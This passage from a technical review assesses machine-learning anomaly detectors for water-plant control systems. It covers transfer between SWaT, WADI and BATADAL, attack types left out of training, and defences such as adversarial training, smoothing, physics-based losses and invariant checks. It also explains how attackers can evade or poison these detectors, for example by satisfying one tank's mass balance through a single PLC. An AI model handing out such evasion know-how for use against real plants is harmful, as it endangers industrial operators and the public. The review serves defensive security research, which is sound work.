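| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.509 | 0.590 |
| Graph network with convolutions | 0.364 | 0.571 |
| AutoGraph-TConv, a graph model over several time scales | 0.256 | 0.574 |

Gümüş and colleagues write that the autoencoder consistently outperforms ordinary convolutional networks on plant data, but one of those networks beat it by 0.03 on BATADAL. The autoencoder is still the safer choice of the two, because it beat that network by 0.17 on SWaT.

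The best score on SWaT here, 0.509, is also far below the digital twin's 0.832 on the same plant. How researchers split and score the data can evidently affect results more than a change of plant, so comparing scores from two papers can't show how well a method works at a new plant.

### The same trained model at another plant

Moving a model to a new plant without retraining is difficult because plants differ in their processes and inputs. SWaT treats water in six stages, while WADI stores water and distributes it to consumer tanks according to a preset demand pattern. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports three stages and 127 channels in WADI, while other papers report 123 channels. A model with a fixed list of inputs might not even fit two versions of the same dataset.

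A detector can fail at a new plant even after the channels are matched, because the same physical law can have different constants at each plant. Suppose a detector has learned that a running pump raises a tank's level by 5 cm a minute, and it sounds an alarm when its prediction for the next minute is off by more than 2 cm. At the new plant the pump is identical but the tank has twice the floor area, so the level rises by only 2.5 cm a minute. The prediction is then off by 2.5 cm, and the alarm sounds whenever the pump runs normally.

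The operators could stop the false alarms by raising the threshold to 3 cm, but the detector would then accept any rise between 2 and 8 cm a minute. It would not sound an alarm if the tank began to fill at 7.5 cm a minute, three times its normal rate.

Rescaling each channel to its own average and spread corrects for differences in units and ranges, but not in control logic. One plant may start a pump when a tank is 30% full and another when electricity is cheap, and a detector that has learned the first rule would flag pump starts that follow the second. Rescaling also requires a record of normal operation at the new plant, which reusing a trained detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

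One recent result looks much better than this reasoning suggests. In *Ti-iLSTM*, Joshi, Zahid and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network on SWaT and ran it on WADI without retraining. The network uses only ten channels and windows of ten readings, so it can run on hardware like a PLC. Its F1 was about 0.98 on SWaT and 0.96 on WADI.

However, Joshi and colleagues ignored the dataset's attack labels and created their own from simple process rules about how sensors and actuators should behave together. A high F1 score therefore means that the network's output matches the rules. That may be useful for detecting rule violations, but a plant that already has such rules could run them directly. The result gives little indication of how many of WADI's 15 attacks the network would catch.

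### Pretrained models and adaptation

Pretrained time-series models offer another way to avoid training at the new plant. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies one such model, TimesFM, to SWaT with no further training. TimesFM uses the last 100 readings of a channel to forecast the next 32.

TimesFM handles one channel at a time, so it can be used at plants with different numbers of channels, but its forecast for a tank's level does not use the inflow. Kravchik and Shabtai found that even one extra related channel made evasion much harder. A detector built from separate forecasts may therefore be easy to move between plants but lack much of the protection that the physical links between channels are supposed to give. In the TimesFM study, the researchers also rescaled each SWaT channel to an average of zero and a standard deviation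 of one, so the system around the model still relies on the plant's data even though the model needs no training there.

Other methods adapt a detector with unlabelled data from the new plant. *An Adversarial Zero-Shot Learning Approach for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate IoT Traffic* (2026) points out that such tuning weakens any claim that the detector works without retraining. "Adversarial" in the title refers to a training technique, not an attack.

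*Medoid Prototype Alignment for Cross-Plant Unknown Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested a classifier on transfers between a gas system and a water-storage system. The classifier learned one type of attack at the first plant and had to detect another type at the second. Wang used PCA to reduce each plant's data to the same number of dimensions, chose typical records from each plant, and trained the model to align the two sets. Its F1 averaged 0.838 over four transfers, compared with 0.14 to 0.40 for five ordinary classifiers.

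The gap shows that some adaptation is necessary, but not that this kind is the best, because none of the five comparison methods adapted at all. PCA also gives each plant its own axes, so the first dimension for gas may not mean the same thing as the first for water, and an unadapted classifier receives nearly arbitrary inputs. One was right only 33% of the time and would have been right about 67% of the time with its answers reversed.

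A bigger problem for practical use is that the method adapts to the same records it then labels, including the attacks. A plant installing its first detector would normally have no attacks in its records. If it did, they would contaminate the data the method adapts to, which is the problem described in poisoning studies.

### Attack types absent from training

A new plant may also face attacks that are absent from the old plant's data. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, isolated this problem by keeping the plant the same and changing only the attacks. They used 274,628 network packets from a small gas pipeline, with 35 types of attack in seven categories. They trained three supervised classifiers, leaving one attack type or category out of the training data at a time, and measured how much of it each classifier still caught.

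Recall fell to between 3.2% and 14.7% for some attack types. A random forest caught 97.8% of the packets that tampered with control parameters when it had trained on that category of attack, and 2.2% when it had not. A recurrent network's recall on false commands to actuators fell from 90.3% to 6.3%.

The random forest and the recurrent network still caught nearly all the packets with malicious function codes when that attack was left out of training, probably because other attacks in the training data also used codes that never appear in normal traffic. The classifiers also detected absurd pressure readings that they had not trained on, but often missed false readings within the normal range. Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had mostly memorised the attacks instead of learning how the pipeline behaves. Buyers of a supervised detector should therefore ask for its recall on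 attack types that the vendor left out of training.

Detectors trained only on normal data cannot memorise attacks, but each can still miss whole classes of them. In a separate test, Wolsing and colleagues ran two such detectors on network traffic, one checking the average time between messages and the other checking their order. The timing detector caught 98% of the packets in an attack that altered data in transit, but none in a set of more varied manipulations on a power grid. The order detector caught none in the first attack and 95% in the power-grid set. Running both would have caught far more than improving either one.

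### No combined test

No published study appears to have tested the same detector against adversarial inputs, with missing sensors and at a new plant. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* covers only contaminated training data, and Zhevnenko et al. left out adversarial inputs. Jia et al. and Erba et al. each attacked detectors at two water plants but trained a separate detector for each.

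The missing combination matters because the problems could make one another worse. Operators who move a detector to a new plant will probably have to raise its threshold to stop false alarms, which also lets an attacker change readings further without being detected. A detector that resisted attacks at its original plant may therefore resist them less well after the move, even if its F1 on ordinary anomalies does not fall.

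## What defences have achieved

Researchers have tried to protect learned detectors by training them on altered inputs, cleaning inputs before scoring them, and adding physical rules. These defences can look better than they are if they are tested only against attacks designed for the undefended detector. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* notes that defences tested this way routinely collapse once an attacker knows about them and adapts. For example, SWaT's rule checkers stopped catching altered inputs once Jia and colleagues adapted their attack.

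A defence can also make a model worse in other ways. Windmann and colleagues found that PGD training helped where noise was the main problem but hurt where readings were stuck or missing.

### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data. Mądry and colleagues write its aim as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the change δ, within the budget, that most increases the model's loss on each training example x. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the average loss on those altered examples. The method needs the correct answer y for each example, but a detector trained only on normal data has examples of only one answer, "normal".

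Erba and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not apply to such detectors, because the defender doesn't know what the attacks will look like. This is convincing for evasion, where the attacker disguises readings from a real attack, since a defender with no recorded attacks has nothing to disguise. Adding disguised attacks to the normal training data would even teach the detector to accept them.

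But the argument doesn't cover alarm flooding, where the attacker starts with normal readings. The defender has plenty of those, so it can train a defence without attack data by altering normal readings with FGSM or PGD and training an autoencoder to recover the originals.

This training can also make the detector miss real faults. Suppose it works perfectly on a plant with 51 channels, and an attacker moves every rescaled channel by 0.1. The autoencoder returns the original values, so the squared errors add up to 51 × 0.01 = 0.51, and the alarm threshold must be above that to prevent a false alarm. The detector would then miss a real fault that moved one channel by 0.7, because its squared error is only 0.49.

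A defender could also create artificial anomalies, as Park and colleagues did to train their imputation method, and then disguise them. How much this helps against evasion would depend on how closely the artificial anomalies resemble real attacks.

### Learning to recognise tampering

Jia and colleagues left their detector unchanged and trained two separate classifiers, a small neural network and a random forest, to tell altered from original data. Half of the training and test samples were altered, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on SWaT, with the neural network first.

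| Changes in the training data | Tested on: sensors by 1% | Sensors by 10% | Sensors by 1%, plus actuators | Sensors by 10%, plus actuators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors by 1% | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| Sensors by 10% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.99 |
| Sensors by 1%, plus actuators | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
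| Sensors by 10%, plus actuators | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that this kind of defence is difficult unless the changes are large or the defender knows what they look like. The lower three rows support this, since the classifiers trained on larger changes did no better than guessing when the only change was 1% to the sensors. In the first row, however, the random forest trained on the smallest changes recognised all four kinds with an accuracy of 0.99. On WADI, the random forest did at least that well in every combination, while the neural network again failed on sensor changes after training on changes that included actuators. Defenders should therefore train on the smallest changes available.

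The researchers designed the altered inputs to fool only the recurrent network, whereas an attacker who knew about the classifiers would try to fool them too. The even split between altered and original data makes the classifiers look more practical than they are. At a plant where nearly all the data are genuine, wrongly flagging 1% of readings would mean 36 false alarms an hour at one reading a second. If the researchers shuffled the recording before splitting it, leakage would have made the test easier still.

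### Adversarial training against a query-based attack

The query-based test by Ghosh and colleagues is harder because the attack adjusts the readings in response to the defended detector's output. They tested two detectors both with and without adversarial training. One is a decision tree, and the other is naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats its inputs as independent of one another.

| Detector | Data | Adversarial training | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after | Precision / recall after |
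|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | BATADAL | No | 0.683 | 0.002 | 0 / 0 |
| Decision tree | BATADAL | Yes | 0.671 | 0.263 | 0.05 / 0.37 |
| Naive Bayes | SWaT | No | 0.844 | 0.502 | 0 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes | SWaT | Yes | 0.844 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

Adversarial training helped the decision tree, but not enough to make it useful. Its scores under attack imply that it flagged about 75% of normal samples and only 37% of attack samples, so an alarm was evidence against an attack.

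Naive Bayes got worse with adversarial training. It missed every attack sample with or without the training, but the share of normal samples it falsely flagged rose from about 43% to 100%. This result is a little suspicious because the two versions' scores on unaltered data are identical to four decimal places, which is unusual for models trained differently.

It is also unclear whether adversarial training made the decision tree worse on ordinary data. Its precision on that data fell from 0.165 to 0.118, while its recall rose from 0.508 to 0.592. But the adversarially trained version's scores imply that about 7% of the test samples were attacks, compared with about 10% for the other BATADAL detectors. Either the researchers used different test data or one of the figures is wrong.

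Results from two detectors, each tested on a different dataset, show that a defender shouldn't assume adversarial training is harmless, and should test the retrained detector for false alarms as well as missed attacks. Two detectors are too few to show whether adversarial training works in general.

### Altered samples as a substitute for attack data

Mustafa and colleagues added altered samples to SWaT's normal recording to make up for missing attack data. They reported 95% accuracy on the attack recording, but this figure does not show the large differences between their three classifiers.

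| Classifier | Attack samples caught, of 53,900 | Normal samples flagged, of 396,019 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, best run | 34,060 | 0 |
| Single decision tree, best run | 31,973 | 65 |
| Single decision tree, worst run | 46 | 84 |
| Random forest, every run | 0 | 0 |

Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, caught 63% of the attack samples with no false alarms. This result is less impressive because the altered samples came from the same recording. The random forest never raised an alarm, but the paper reports a recall of 1.0 for it because the researchers calculated recall for the normal samples instead of the attacks.

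This test measures whether generated samples can stand in for recorded attacks, and the results depended heavily on the classifier and, for the single tree, on the run. The trained classifiers never faced altered inputs, so the test can't show whether they would resist an adversarial attack.

### Smoothing and projection

A smoothing filter replaces each reading with a weighted average of its neighbours, so a brief change has less effect on the detector. One of the neural networks that Ghosh and colleagues tested on SWaT uses a filter that spans 101 readings. With equal weights, changing one reading by 10 units would change the average by only about 0.1. But a change that lasts for the whole span passes through in full.

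This network kept an accuracy of 0.67 under the query-based attack, the highest of the 14, but it raised so many false alarms that the filter clearly did not prevent alarm flooding. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that smoothing may have dampened the altered readings. They did not test the same network without the filter, so the network's design or training could also explain its accuracy.

Smoothing should help against random noise too, but it slows detection. A symmetric filter of this length delays a sudden change by about 50 seconds at SWaT's rate of one reading a second. It also weakens the signal from a real anomaly that lasts only a few seconds. Studies of filters should report time to detection, which accuracy doesn't measure.

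Projection moves an input to the nearest one that fits the model of normal operation. If two gauges should agree but read 5.0 and 5.6, the nearest pair that agrees is 5.3 and 5.3. A classifier can use the corrected readings alone, but an anomaly detector can't, because the correction removes the disagreement that was evidence of an anomaly. The detector has to score the distance between the original and corrected readings, and an attacker can try to keep that distance small.

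The approximate projection autoencoder, from 2021, combines projection with weights on the input features. Ghosh and colleagues write that it significantly improved both detection and robustness, but it was not among the 14 detectors they tested. Their results therefore can't show how it would do against an attack that adapts to it.

### Physical laws in the training loss

A detector can also learn physics more directly if its training penalises forecasts that break a physical law. Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber-Resilient Digital Twins*, built a forecasting network of this kind for SWaT and WADI. The same lead authors developed the graph model of the BATADAL network that coped well with hidden sensors. In simplified form, the new network's training loss is

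‖y − ŷ‖² / σ² + λ · (q_in − q_out − A · dh/dt)²

The first term is the ordinary forecasting error, scaled by the noise in the data. The second, weighted by λ, grows when the forecast flows and tank level violate conservation of mass. In the earlier example of a 2-square-metre tank with an inflow of 3 and an outflow of 2, a forecast rise of 0.8 metres an hour instead of 0.5 would leave a gap of 3 − 2 − (2 × 0.8) = −0.6, and the penalty would be 0.36λ. A further term penalises forecasts that don't fit the expected pressure loss in the pipes.

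A second network then classifies the last 50 forecasting errors as normal, an attack on one part of the plant, or an attack on several parts. The researchers train it on labelled examples, which they supplement with simulated attacks.

On unaltered SWaT data, the detector had an F1 of 0.894. Removing the mass-balance term, a physical constraint, lowered F1 to 0.853, doubled the share of normal samples flagged from 3.3% to 6.7%, and raised the average time to detect an attack from 44 to 62 seconds.

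The researchers also tested the detector against adversarial inputs, with missing sensors and at a new plant, which hardly anyone else has done with a single detector. They ran the tests separately, so it is still unknown how well the detector would resist an attack at a new plant or while sensors are missing.

| Test | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with full access, SWaT (ε of 0.1 and 0.3) | 0.862 | | 0.781 |
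| PGD with full access, SWaT (ε of 0.1 and 0.3) | 0.847 | | 0.753 |
| Black-box transfer, SWaT (ε of 0.1 and 0.3) | 0.876 | | 0.829 |
| Random loss of 10%, 20% and 30% of sensors, SWaT | 0.871 | 0.834 | 0.781 |
| Random loss of 10%, 20% and 30% of sensors, WADI | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.762 |

These F1 scores fall much less than those in most earlier attack studies. Under the strongest attack, PGD with an ε of 0.3, the reported evasion rate was 22.2%, which matches eight of SWaT's 36 attacks. Losing 30% of the sensors lowered F1 about as much as FGSM at the same ε, and nearly doubled the average detection time, to 83 seconds.

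Moving the detector to another plant hurt its performance more than any of the attacks did. A version trained on SWaT had an F1 of 0.647 on WADI, compared with 0.866 for one trained on WADI. The SWaT-trained version flagged 18.3% of normal samples, or about 11 minutes of false alarms per hour of normal operation. Further training on 10% of WADI's normal data raised its F1 to 0.782, and training on 50% raised it to 0.831. Most of what the detector had learned was evidently specific to SWaT, even though conservation of mass holds at both plants.

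Homaei and colleagues credit the physical constraint with making the detector robust to adversarial inputs. This is plausible but untested, because they tested the detector without the constraint only on unaltered data and didn't attack any of the detectors they used for comparison. The second network or the forecasting design could be responsible instead. As they describe it, the running system compares readings with forecasts and doesn't check the readings directly against the conservation law, so the constraint can help only by improving the forecasts.

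The researchers also did not fully adapt their attacks to the defence. They acknowledge that an attacker who satisfied every conservation equation could get past the physical check, but they exclude this attacker as unrealistic because it would need access to all the PLCs at once. That seems too optimistic, since satisfying one tank's mass balance takes only the channels in that equation, and a single PLC may handle all of them. The constraints also leave out the plant's chemistry, and the study doesn't cover direct attacks on actuators.

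The 3.3% false-alarm rate could also be a problem, since it would give operators about two minutes of false alarms an hour. A stricter setting reduced the rate to 1.1%, but lowered F1 to 0.874 and delayed detection by 12.5 seconds. The robustness results use the looser setting's F1 as their baseline, so a buyer who needs few false alarms can't tell how the detector would perform under attack at the stricter setting.

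### Invariants as separate checks

Invariants can also be checked outside the detector, as in SWaT's rule checkers. The number of rules is a poor measure of the protection they give. In Jia and colleagues' first test, before the attack adapted, one rule was involved in 71% of the detections, and the altered inputs never violated seven of the others. A defender should test which rules detect attacks and add checks for attacks that only one rule detects.

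*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (September 2026) uses invariants to defend against poisoned training data, rather than against evasion of a finished detector. In federated learning, several plants train a shared detector by exchanging model updates while keeping their own readings private. An intruder at one plant could train on false readings so that the shared detector learns to accept a planned attack. The central server receives only the update, so it can't inspect the data behind it.

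In the proposed defence, the server accepts an update only with a cryptographic proof that the plant's training data satisfy a set of invariants. The proof doesn't reveal the readings. The researchers found the invariants automatically from clean recordings of SWaT, WADI and BATADAL. The check rejected none of 25 honest datasets, and on SWaT and BATADAL it rejected every fabrication that broke the relations between channels. Four of seven existing methods for combining updates let through 73% to 100% of the fabrications that violated physics.

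This study did adapt its attack to the defence. The attacker controlled three of ten plants, knew all the invariants and their tolerances, and adjusted the false data to satisfy them. With nine invariants, the check still prevented 78% of the loss in recall that poisoning would otherwise have caused on the targeted attacks (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). For example, if poisoning alone would have lowered recall by 50 percentage points, the loss with the check would be about 11 points. Satisfying the invariants evidently made the false data much less harmful, although the wide interval leaves the size of the benefit uncertain.

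The main weakness of invariants is coverage. Five invariants detected 12 of 35 SWaT attacks, and nine detected 20. Invariants can cover only what a plant measures. An attack may break none of them if it targets a stage without meters or stays within normal noise. More meters would help, but they cost money and need maintenance.

The check also does not stop an intruder who manipulates the model update, and in the tests it let through every attack of that kind. It relies on each plant training on the data it submitted for the proof, but an intruder could submit genuine readings and train on false ones. The server would still need a separate defence that examines the updates.
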